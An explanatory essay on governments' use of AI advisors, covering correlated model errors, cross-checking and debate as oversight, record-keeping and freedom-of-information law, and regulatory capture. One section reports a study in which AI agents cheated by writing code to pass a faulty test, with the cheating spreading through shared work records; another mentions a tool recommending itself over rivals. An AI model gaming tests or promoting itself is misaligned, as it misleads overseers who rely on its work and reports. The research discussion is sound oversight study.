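*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

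Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, comparing each only with similarly capable models from other developers. So a department that upgrades both its advisor and its checker may get fewer errors overall, but both models may make the same mistake in a larger share of the cases where errors remain.

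Newer results are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. Errors by frontier models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as for pairs of Google's models (0.40).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the test most like checking a briefing. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and said whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula above, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had the most similar errors of any pair.

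Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people interpret differently, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. But even on sentences that at least 80% of people read the same way, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. By a rough estimate, panels of people seem about twice as independent.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That rate, 5.2%, is more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted, although 17 problems give only a rough estimate. The models may have given different wrong answers, which might have warned a reader, but a department that consulted all 67 on those problems would have had no correct answer to choose from.

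Models may also make similar errors when they forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates the similarity because Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). Two models that always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors simply because they faced the same outcomes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 for rough numerical estimates, after limiting the influence of extreme cases. Averaging three models' estimates of a policy's cost would therefore probably remove much less error than an official might hope.

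Officials also ask models for ideas, where there is no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models' answers to the same open-ended question scored 71 to 82% on a measure of similarity in meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to one question will look alike even when they contain different ideas, and that nobody measured how similar people's answers would be. They still found some excess similarity after allowing for the effect of the shared question. The evidence is too weak to show that three models would offer a minister the same three options, but an official could easily check this herself.

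### Why different companies' models fail together

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. If a mistaken claim about benefit fraud appears on thousands of web pages, every model may learn it. Spiro found that the three models were most biased on subjects similar to those on which human forecasters had been biased before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that the models learned the bias from people, although the comparison used only five subjects.

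Developers also use similar methods, and the people who rate answers at different companies probably have similar preferences. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between capability and shared mistakes in models trained to follow instructions, like the assistants that officials use.

A developer may also train one model on another's answers, which can pass on mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that traced behaviour shared by different companies' models to this practice and to common training data and methods. There is no good estimate of how much each cause contributes.

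Two models whose errors are otherwise independent would still both repeat a wrong figure if they took it from the same audit, as several agencies repeated Curveball's claims. Most of the experiments above gave the models little to read beyond the question, so they don't measure this risk.

### Disagreement is more useful than a vote

A department that takes the majority answer from several models may get less accurate advice than if it used only the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the others often outvoted it. In Kohli's experiments, too, the panel did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible gain on one set of sentences.

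The second model is better used to find disagreements, which show a person which answers to check. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but when any disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1%.

How many errors one AI model catches in another's work depends on how accurate both models are and how much their errors overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the rate at which two models make the same error as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the rate expected if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the effect of the correlation.

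Suppose the department's advisor is a frontier model that gets 5% of the claims in its briefings wrong. The department could check it with another frontier model with the same error rate, or with an open-weight model that gets 20% wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models, so the weaker checker's errors overlap with the advisor's much less than the other frontier model's do. These are the results for 1,000 yes-or-no claims, of which the advisor gets 50 wrong.

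| Checker | Errors that both models make | Disagreements for a person to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Second frontier model (ρ = 0.42) | 22 | 55 |
| Weaker open-weight model (ρ = 0.07) | 16 | 218 |

The weaker model catches more errors than the second frontier model but creates four times as much work. The extra work might be worthwhile for a decision to send troops, but probably not for a routine letter. The figures depend on the invented error rates. If the weaker model were wrong 40% of the time, it would miss more errors than the second frontier model.

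Choosing a model from a different developer may achieve little. When Gorbett and colleagues paired open-weight models from different developers instead of the same one, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 on one of their measures, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure it rose slightly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure*, had more success by choosing models whose text differed in structure as well as meaning. Groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the shared errors in place.

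A checker can also overrate work that resembles its own. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. An official should therefore ask the checker to answer the question itself before it sees the advisor's answer.

### Bad habits can spread between models

Models that share a workspace can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and would fail correct code. The agents could report the fault or submit honest code, but were told not to write code designed to pass the faulty test. They could also open a record of their teammates' work.

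Only 4% of agents cheated when the record contained nothing but honest work. When it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but this didn't stop the cheating. Of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 34% went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but if somebody had, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

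Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Switching to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. New agents that received only the old agents' notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

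All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may be very different for policy work. Still, if a department's software accepts any briefing in which every claim has a citation, one model might cite reports it hasn't opened, and others might do the same after seeing the briefing approved. The department should therefore keep checkers from seeing each other's work until they have finished. It should also remove rejected drafts from shared folders, because other models may copy them even if they are marked as rejected.

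### Setting models against each other

Another approach is to have two models argue for opposite conclusions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when competition between self-interested advisors can protect a decision-maker who can't tell whether either is misleading her. For example, if a vendor's advisor hid four bad audits of its software, a rival vendor's advisor would willingly show them to the minister. She would then see all the audits without having to know how many exist or work out either advisor's motives.

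This only works if someone who has the evidence also benefits from revealing it. If another study found that hiring caseworkers was cheaper than either vendor's software, both advisors would leave it out.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth but can lie, and each has a known bias. If both are biased in the same direction, she never gains by consulting the second. The published version (2001) shows that she always gains if they are biased in opposite directions, and that she may learn the whole truth if they can also rebut each other. A minister whose two AI advisors both favour automation might therefore learn no more from both than from one.

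Telling a model to argue against automation doesn't fully solve this, because a model given that role may still not have an opposing interest. It might argue half-heartedly, or share a mistaken belief with its opponent that neither would challenge.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone might recognise it once an opponent points it out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early trials with short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Later trials had better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without this advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. A minister who has no time to read forty documents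 is in a similar position to the judges who couldn't see the text, so debate may suit her better than it suits an expert.

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is good evidence for hearing both sides, but the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten after a debate. Groups of people who combined their answers in a weighted vote were right 65.3% of the time.

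The results were less consistent when AI models acted as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A department that used models for both the debate and the verdict could therefore get worse answers than it would without a debate.

Debate also struggles when the judge can't check the arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones. The honest debater may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. The paper offers new rules to prevent this, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers simpler ones with stronger guarantees. But both sets of rules work only for problems that can be divided so that, roughly, small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole answer.

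Many policy questions may not divide this way. Whether the fraud software will still deter fraud in five years depends on how claimants adapt, which neither the debaters nor the minister can look up. Whether a 5% fall in overpayments justifies stopping 310 people's payments by mistake is partly a question of values. A debate can give the minister better arguments on such questions, but the more persuasive side may be wrong.

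### A procedure for one briefing

Suppose the official has a day to check the briefing on whether to renew the fraud software. She could do the following:

1. Put the question to models from two providers in separate conversations, without mentioning what the minister wants. For an important decision, one of them could be an open-weight model that the department runs itself.
2. Have each model find its own sources, then trace the citations back to the original documents. Two reports based on the same trial count as one source.
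3. Keep each model's draft from the other until both have finished, then compare the drafts.
4. Repeat the main questions in new conversations, once with the vendor's name swapped for a rival's and once with the question reversed.
5. Send every disagreement or changed answer to a person who can open the original documents. The minister should see any that remain unresolved.

Reversing a question can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. The official might ask whether overpayments fell more in offices with the software, and then whether they fell more in offices without it. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share at least one error. When Gorbett and colleagues tried this with pairs of opposite claims, 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers showed up as contradictions. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected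 the true claim and accepted the false one, so its answers were consistent and the reversal did not expose the shared error.

The checking should fit within the day. If the briefing makes 40 factual claims, the error rates in the table imply about two disagreements with a second frontier model, or nine with the weaker one. They also imply that the finished briefing would still contain an average of 0.6 to 0.9 errors that both models had approved.

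The procedure can't find an audit that the vendor never published, or one that both searches missed. It may also miss text planted online, because both models could find the same pages. Two products built on the same underlying model could share a planted loyalty. And if both models learned from similar text that cutting fraud matters more than paying people on time, they might both put the 310 mistakes in the last paragraph of their drafts, whichever vendor was named. Someone who works from the original evidence without seeing either draft has a better chance of noticing. Analysts should therefore still redo some briefings by hand, even when the models agree.

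## Can the public find out what an AI advised?

Outsiders sometimes find a fault that every check inside government missed, as Chris Rudge did with Deloitte's report for the Australian government. He had a published text with footnotes to examine. But when an official asks a chatbot for help with a briefing, the question and answer may exist only in a chat window, and the finished briefing may mention neither. A journalist, court or parliamentary committee can obtain them later only if somebody kept them and the law doesn't let the government withhold them.

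### What a reviewer would need

Suppose the welfare minister renews the fraud software contract, and two years later a newspaper discovers that her briefing left out a damaging audit. The AI advisor may have missed the audit, or found it and left it out, or an official may have cut it from the draft. A reviewer would need several records to find out which of these happened.

| Record | What the reviewer could check |
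|---|---|
| Model, exact version and date | Whether that version had a known fault |
| Standing instructions | Whether the provider or department had steered the answer |
| Prompts and pasted documents | Whether the official had revealed what the minister wanted |
| Search results and documents opened | Whether the model had found the audit |
| The model's answer | Whether the answer mentioned the audit |
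| Edits up to the final paper | Whether a person removed it |

Asking the model again is a poor substitute for records of what it advised. Its answers vary from one run to the next, the provider may have retired that version, and any web search it ran would return today's pages. Even complete records wouldn't explain why the model dropped the audit, but a reviewer could compare them with records from other briefings and look for a pattern.

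AlgorithmWatch points out that the UK government's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate AI output, but assumes that the reviewer can identify what the AI contributed. Once an official has edited an AI draft, nobody can tell which parts came from the AI without a copy of the original.

### What the law requires

The UK has the clearest published rules on chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Freedom of Information Act, explains in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the act covers both the prompts and the output when public staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. The authority should also move official material into its own records system, with a set retention period. It can't withhold an AI's answer merely because it is wrong. The ICO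 stresses in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) that none of this changes the law.

But the act only gives people a right to information that an authority already has, and doesn't oblige officials to create a record. Section 35 also lets departments withhold material about the making of government policy, unless the public interest favours release.

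American law is stricter about keeping records. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, but the US Freedom of Information Act lets them withhold internal advice written before a decision if they can foresee that releasing it would do harm. They can no longer withhold it on this basis after 25 years. Agencies must usually release purely factual material, but in *Montrose Chemical v. Train* (1974) an appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold staff summaries of a public hearing, because choosing which facts to include was part of the agency's deliberation. An agency could make the same argument about an AI summary. The public would then be unable to see which facts the model selected, and a biased or captured advisor would do its damage through that selection. A court might answer that a model's choices are not the agency's deliberation,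 at least until an official adopts them.

German ministries must keep files that let others follow how a matter developed. Under Germany's freedom of information law, people can ask for any record that serves an official purpose, but not for drafts and notes that were never meant for the file. In 2021 the Federal Administrative Court ruled on similar grounds that the interior ministry didn't have to release its private messages on Twitter, because they were informal and didn't belong in its files. A ministry could use the same argument to withhold a minister's conversations with a chatbot.

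German ministries can also refuse to release preparatory work if early disclosure would defeat the purpose of a decision. This exemption does not normally cover expert opinions from third parties. It is unclear whether an AI model's answer would count as one.

### Peter Kyle's seven questions

The best-known test came in January 2025, when someone asked the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state. Kyle had said publicly that he used the chatbot in his job. The department refused because of the cost (DSIT, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). It estimated that separating his personal conversations from his official ones would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work.

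It suggested asking instead for a plain text copy of his official prompts and the replies, which it could extract within the limit. So the mixture of personal and official chats can't have been the whole problem. The expensive part was a second file of metadata (data about each interaction).

DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), which New Scientist obtained in March, contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners, asked twice what digital inclusion means, and wanted simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". His only policy question was why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including cost, a lack of skills and too little government support. It also proposed remedies such as grants and training, and cited no sources.

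The release showed that a minister's prompts can be public records. It includes the prompts and answers, but not the dates, model version or standing instructions that a reviewer would also need. Nobody can tell from it whether the list of remedies influenced anything Kyle did.

### The requests that followed

More requests soon followed, and DSIT published several replies on 10 April 2025. One requester wanted the official prompts of four other ministers in the department. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held such information but withheld it, so at least one of the four had apparently used a chatbot for work. Another requester asked for conversations that ministers had held through their government email accounts, and DSIT replied that it held none (*ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails*, 2025). Both replies can be accurate if the ministers used other accounts. The department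 also refused two broader requests, for the chatbot records of all UK ministers and of its own employees.

AlgorithmWatch reports that the government rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". In law, a request can be vexatious without the requester being malicious. In *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025), DSIT refused a request for staff emails and Teams messages about the New Scientist story. It called the request vexatious solely because of the burden of picking out exempt material scattered through a large volume of messages. The same argument would work against most requests for a year of somebody's chats.

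A request for a minister's chatbot prompts may also find nothing, even if she reads AI-assisted papers every day. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had not used any chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). But Narayan (2026), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, told parliament that the department's officials use Copilot and similar tools across their work. In the Cabinet Office's answer to the same question, Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, said that officials drafting legislation most commonly use AI to check and critique their drafts.

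Some requesters have started to ask about senior officials' use of AI. The Australian Department of Health lists a request for all records, including chat logs, of its secretary's AI use between February and April 2026.

### The German minister's conversations

AlgorithmWatch asked the German government for the official chatbot prompts of three people. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told a newspaper about his long daily sessions with Claude, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots as minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellor's office missed its deadline to reply.

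The digital ministry's answer may be defensible if it regards the conversations as private thinking that never belonged in a file. But AlgorithmWatch makes the stronger argument, that it is hard to see how a minister's thoughts about his work could fall outside his role. If Wildberger asks Claude to structure his ideas on a bill and gives his staff the result, the conversation has contributed to an official decision, whichever account he used. Under the ministry's approach, the public can learn of an AI's influence on a minister only if he chooses to talk about it.

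### The tariff formula

In April 2025 the US announced tariffs on most of the world. The Office of the US Trade Representative published the formula behind them. It included two economic quantities, but the values chosen for them, 4 and 0.25, multiply to 1 and so cancel out. The formula therefore reduces to the US trade deficit in goods with a country, divided by US imports from that country. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum tariff of 10%. If the US bought goods worth $100 billion from a country and sold it $40 billion, the formula would give 60% and the tariff would be 30%.

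The claim that officials took this formula from a chatbot rests on the formula matching several chatbots' answers. Those answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch concedes that the claim can't be proved. If officials would have reached the formula half the time without a chatbot, the match can at most double the odds that a chatbot supplied it. Some people also tested chatbots after the announcement, when one with web search might have found the formula in the news.

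Records could have settled whether officials got the tariff formula from a chatbot. A prompt and answer dated before the announcement would show that they did, and an earlier spreadsheet would show that a person had worked it out. Complete logs with no question about tariffs would be evidence against the chatbot claim, although someone could have used a personal phone.

The public may not see such records for years. The Trade Representative's office is subject to freedom of information requests but could try to withhold the material as internal advice. The president's closest advisers are exempt, and the Presidential Records Act opens their papers to requests only five years after a president leaves office.

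### What the registers list

A government can also publish information about its AI tools before anyone requests it. Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told parliament that all UK departments and arm's-length bodies have had to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since February 2024. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public. When an MP asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, pointed to the records published under the standard and said departments were adding more.

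These records can be useful, as the one for Redbox was. But a register of tools doesn't show which briefings relied on the tools or what the tools advised. A department might also decide that a general office assistant such as Copilot doesn't significantly influence decisions, and so publish nothing about it.

Some departments may not know what an AI advised them. The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces, according to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. If one of its models turned out to have a serious fault, the ministry would have to ask its staff which papers they had used it for.

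### When a contract leaves nothing to disclose

Governments have good reasons to stop a provider from keeping what officials type, since stored conversations could leak and the provider might train its next model on them. A contract can therefore require the provider to delete each prompt and answer as soon as it has processed them. If the department's own software doesn't save them either, no copy exists when somebody asks for one. The department can then truthfully reply that it holds nothing, even after searching the tool as the ICO requires. In the UK, destroying a record to block a request that has already arrived is a crime, but routine deletion before then usually isn't.

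Even the evidence that a conversation took place can disappear. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reported no logged attempts by ministers to reach ChatGPT from government devices. Those logs are kept for six months and wouldn't cover a minister's own phone.

A department can keep a record of what an AI advised by writing two requirements into the contract. The software must copy each conversation, with the model version and search results, to the department's archive, and the provider must then delete everything it holds. The archived copy matters most for secret work, where it may be the only one. Anthropic, for instance, couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

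### The objections to disclosure

Tony Blair, whose government passed the Freedom of Information Act, came to see it as one of his worst mistakes. Many politicians share his worry that people won't be frank if they expect to read their words in a newspaper. But Worthy (2025) argues in *Freedom of Information* that the act has mostly strengthened democracy.

Publishing officials' conversations with chatbots may discourage them from asking useful questions. A science minister should ask what antimatter is, but if newspapers mock him for it, his successors may ask on a private phone instead. Disclosure might make a civil servant's advice less candid, but it can't do this to a model's advice, because a model has no career to protect. Only the person asking has a reason to hold back. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping a record from the start but releasing it only after the decision.

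The burden on staff is a more practical objection. One person reading a message a minute would need nearly 13 years to read Redbox's 1.3 million messages. Requests are also becoming harder to handle because people now use AI to write them, and practitioners have told the ICO that these requests can be long and repetitive. A department that filed chats by decision would have much less to search. If the fraud software briefing involved 200 messages, an official could read them in under four hours.

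Departments also cite security. The National Archives refused to name its AI tools, saying that naming them would probably make crime harder to prevent or detect. The government would not name the AI that helped to analyse submissions to its defence review, arguing that disclosure "would likely prejudice current and future strategy development and operational capability", according to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*. An attacker who knew which model a ministry used could practise on it, or plant text it was likely to find. But the government had published the names of Redbox's suppliers, so it doesn't treat every model's name as dangerous. Where secrecy is justified, an auditor or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could still read the records.

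### A workable record

A department could keep records at two levels. Its software would automatically save everything in the reviewer's table, which takes almost no staff time. For any paper that goes to a minister, the official would add a short note on how she had used AI. For the fraud software, it might read:

> I used the department's AI advisor on 3 and 4 March to find and summarise audits. It found nine, and I cite six. I added one that it had missed and moved the figure for wrongly stopped payments to the first paragraph. A second model gave a lower estimate of the savings, and I could not resolve the difference (see paragraph 12). The log number is 4471.

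The minister would see the note with the briefing, and the department could publish it after the decision, with redactions where necessary. The department would keep the full log for as long as it kept the briefing. If a provider later announced a fault in that version of the model, staff could search the logs for every paper it was used for.

Government work done through personal chatbot accounts would need its own rule. US federal officials who do government business through a personal messaging account must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days, and a ministry could set the same deadline for chatbot conversations.

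AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behaviour or only creates paperwork, and there is a real risk that officials would paste the same sentence into every note. To check for this, an auditor could compare 20 randomly chosen notes a year with their logs. The auditor could start by questioning any official who wrote that she had checked every source but whose log shows that she approved the draft 40 seconds after it appeared.

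## Would AI advisors be less captured than human experts and lobbies?

Governments took biased advice long before chatbots existed, and much of it left as little record as a minister's private conversation with a chatbot. Industry groups brief ministers over dinner, officials leave for jobs at companies they used to regulate, and lawmakers introduce bills that lobbyists wrote. An AI advisor with a known bias might still be better than some of this.

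### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency that should restrain an industry ends up serving it. The idea is most closely associated with the economist George Stigler, although his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, does not use the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the rules they live under, which are "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He thought any industry with enough political power would try to use the state to keep out new rivals.

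One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits tended to be stricter where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

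Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars have inferred capture too easily from who gains, since almost any rule helps somebody. Under their stricter test, anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest required, in terms that others could disprove. They must then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

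Much of the traditional evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to have the commission that regulated railways abolished. He expected the commission to adopt "the business and railroad view of things". His letter is evidence only of what he predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

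Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where the rule is worse than it should be but better than nothing. They suspect that weak capture is common. Similarly, an AI advisor's bias could make its advice worse but still more useful than no advice.

### How industries influence advice

Lawmakers with little time or staff often take information from people who have a stake in the result. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and mostly Republican state lawmakers together to write ready-made bills that the lawmakers can introduce in their own states. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong and lawmakers paid $50. In the early 1990s, ALEC said it was answering 100 to 200 research requests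 from lawmakers every month.

In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity investigated how often lawmakers copy ready-made bills. They used software to compare nearly a million bills with ready-made ones from groups across the political spectrum, and found at least 10,000 near-copies in eight years, more than 2,100 of which became law. More than 4,000 of the copies benefited industry. Others had aims such as making it easier for soldiers to vote, so copying alone doesn't prove capture.

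Some lawmakers didn't know who had written the bills they introduced. One in Pennsylvania who had sponsored 72 copied bills said he had no way of knowing where they came from. In Colorado, a senator introduced an ALEC bill that would have required people with asbestos-related cancer to file a claim with a compensation trust before suing certain companies. He relied on an expert to explain the bill and didn't know the expert worked for the country's largest business lobby.

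Hertel-Fernandez used leaked ALEC records and a survey, both from 1995, to study where ALEC's bills passed. The bills did better in states whose lawmakers spent less time on legislation and had fewer resources. His 2014 summary for the LSE describes 16 states where lawmakers spent about half their time on the job, earned barely $20,000 a year and had very few staff. The finding is a correlation, but we would expect it if lobbyists fill gaps in analytic capacity.

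Careers and personal connections are another channel. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, their revenue immediately fell by 24%, and the drop lasted. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had apparently been paying partly for access. The figure measures what connections were worth to lobbyists, not how far they changed policy.

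Money matters in less direct ways too. Spotlight on Corruption's *Business groups providing hospitality get most government meetings, new analysis reveals* (2025) found that the business groups giving British departments the most hospitality also got the most meetings with those departments' ministers and senior officials. The hospitality may have led to some of those meetings, or companies with a lot of business before a department may host and meet its officials more often. A consultancy can also advise a department on a rule while working for companies that the rule covers.

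### The case for AI advice

A language model can't take a job with a company it writes about, and it has no election campaign to fund. This rules out two of the usual ways to capture an advisor, though both can still work on the people who build the model or read its advice.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the researcher Carl Shulman made the ambitious argument that AI advisors could have prevented much of the damage from COVID-19. In his view, their advice would have made the right decisions safer for the officials taking them. Local officials who feared blame for an outbreak could have cited honest advice as their reason for reporting it. National leaders would have looked worse when things went wrong if they had ignored advice that the public could also read.

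Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is also about power, and that an opposition party could ask its own advisor how to delay a vaccine until after an election. A similar problem affects one of Shulman's examples, in which an advisor tells a president how to speed up vaccine trials to improve his chances of re-election. The public benefits because faster trials happen to serve both public health and the president's campaign. An advisor that always served the president's re-election would still be captured, even though it would be free of industry lobbies.

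The argument from cost claims less and is easier to accept. A lawmaker with no researcher could ask a model what the asbestos bill would do to patients, who wrote it and which other states introduced it. If Hertel-Fernandez is right about why ALEC's bills passed, the lawmakers with the fewest staff would gain the most.

But AI could replace only part of what ALEC offers. Hertel-Fernandez told the Center for Public Integrity that ALEC also builds lasting social ties with lawmakers from their first election. A model can't supply allies or donors. His study also found that ALEC did best with conservative lawmakers, who might ask a model to draft the same bill.

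The best argument for AI advisors is that people can test them for bias more easily than they can test human experts. Suppose an advisor recommends approval 50% of the time for most companies and 55% of the time for one it favours. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a tester would need about 1,560 varied questions about the favoured company and as many about the others, or roughly 3,100 in total. At ten minutes a question, a human expert would need three months of full-time work, and would probably guess the test's purpose on the first day. A model could answer all the questions in an afternoon. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on using AI to improve how societies find out what is true, adds that researchers can control what a model has seen and repeat the experiment.

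Supporters of AI advice attach conditions to their support. Shulman says it may take a lot of work to improve society's ability to "trust, verify, and test claims of honest AI advice", and he wants that ability to grow faster than manipulative uses of AI. Forethought's essay calls for independent evaluators to publish reports on how truthful models are. It also calls for a government agency that is non-partisan "in practice and not only in name" to use AI for advice or check how others use it, and suggests a law against paying a developer to make its model's answers more favorable to the payer.

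Few of these conditions hold yet. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mainly look for dangerous behaviour, and the US Congress still has no evaluator of its own.

### The case against

A lobbyist usually has opponents. In the 1930s, railways wanted low weight limits on trucks and farmers wanted high ones, so a state legislature could hear from both. If ten departments each hear from a different lobbyist, and half the lobbyists push decisions up by ten points while half push them down by ten, the average effect is zero. If all ten departments use the same AI model and it pushes every decision up by two points, the average effect is two points. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a few AI companies could multiply their power by slightly nudging many decisions in this way.

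In practice, opposing human lobbies don't balance each other. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear?* found that of the 100 organisations with the most access to the European Commission, 84 represented corporate interests. Companies often disagree, but when most want the same thing, officials hear far more from that side.

AI advice may also repeat lobbying already in its training text. The asbestos bill appeared in at least 32 states, and each version carried the name of a local lawmaker. A model trained on these bills might treat them as evidence that many legislatures had independently reached the same view. This could happen without anyone planting text to influence the model, unlike in the earlier example of websites praising the fraud software. Nobody seems to have measured how much lobbying a model absorbs this way, but an industry that publishes more than its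 critics probably has an advantage.

Another objection is that nobody can discipline a model. A civil servant who hides an audit may lose her job, a lawyer who misleads a client may lose his licence, and Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for the Australian report. A department can cancel an AI provider's contract or perhaps sue, but it would struggle to prove that leaving out a paragraph was negligent, and if the contract was worth only $1, it could recover little through a refund. Lobbyists often go unpunished for one-sided briefs too, so AI advisors are harder to hold accountable than professionals, but not necessarily harder than lobbyists.

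Government offices can get research cheaply from organizations with an interest in their decisions. ALEC could charge lawmakers $50 because companies paid for the rest, and AI companies have offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 or less. An introductory discount is ordinary business practice, though, and isn't evidence of slanted advice.

An office that starts with a cheap tool may also keep it for bad reasons. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or slanted tool wins early users and then keeps them by recommending itself over rivals. A department could test for this by asking its AI advisor whether to switch to a rival tool.

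### How much do AI companies lobby?

AI providers also lobby governments the way other companies do. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) found that AI-related meetings and other contacts with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament rose from 42 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025.

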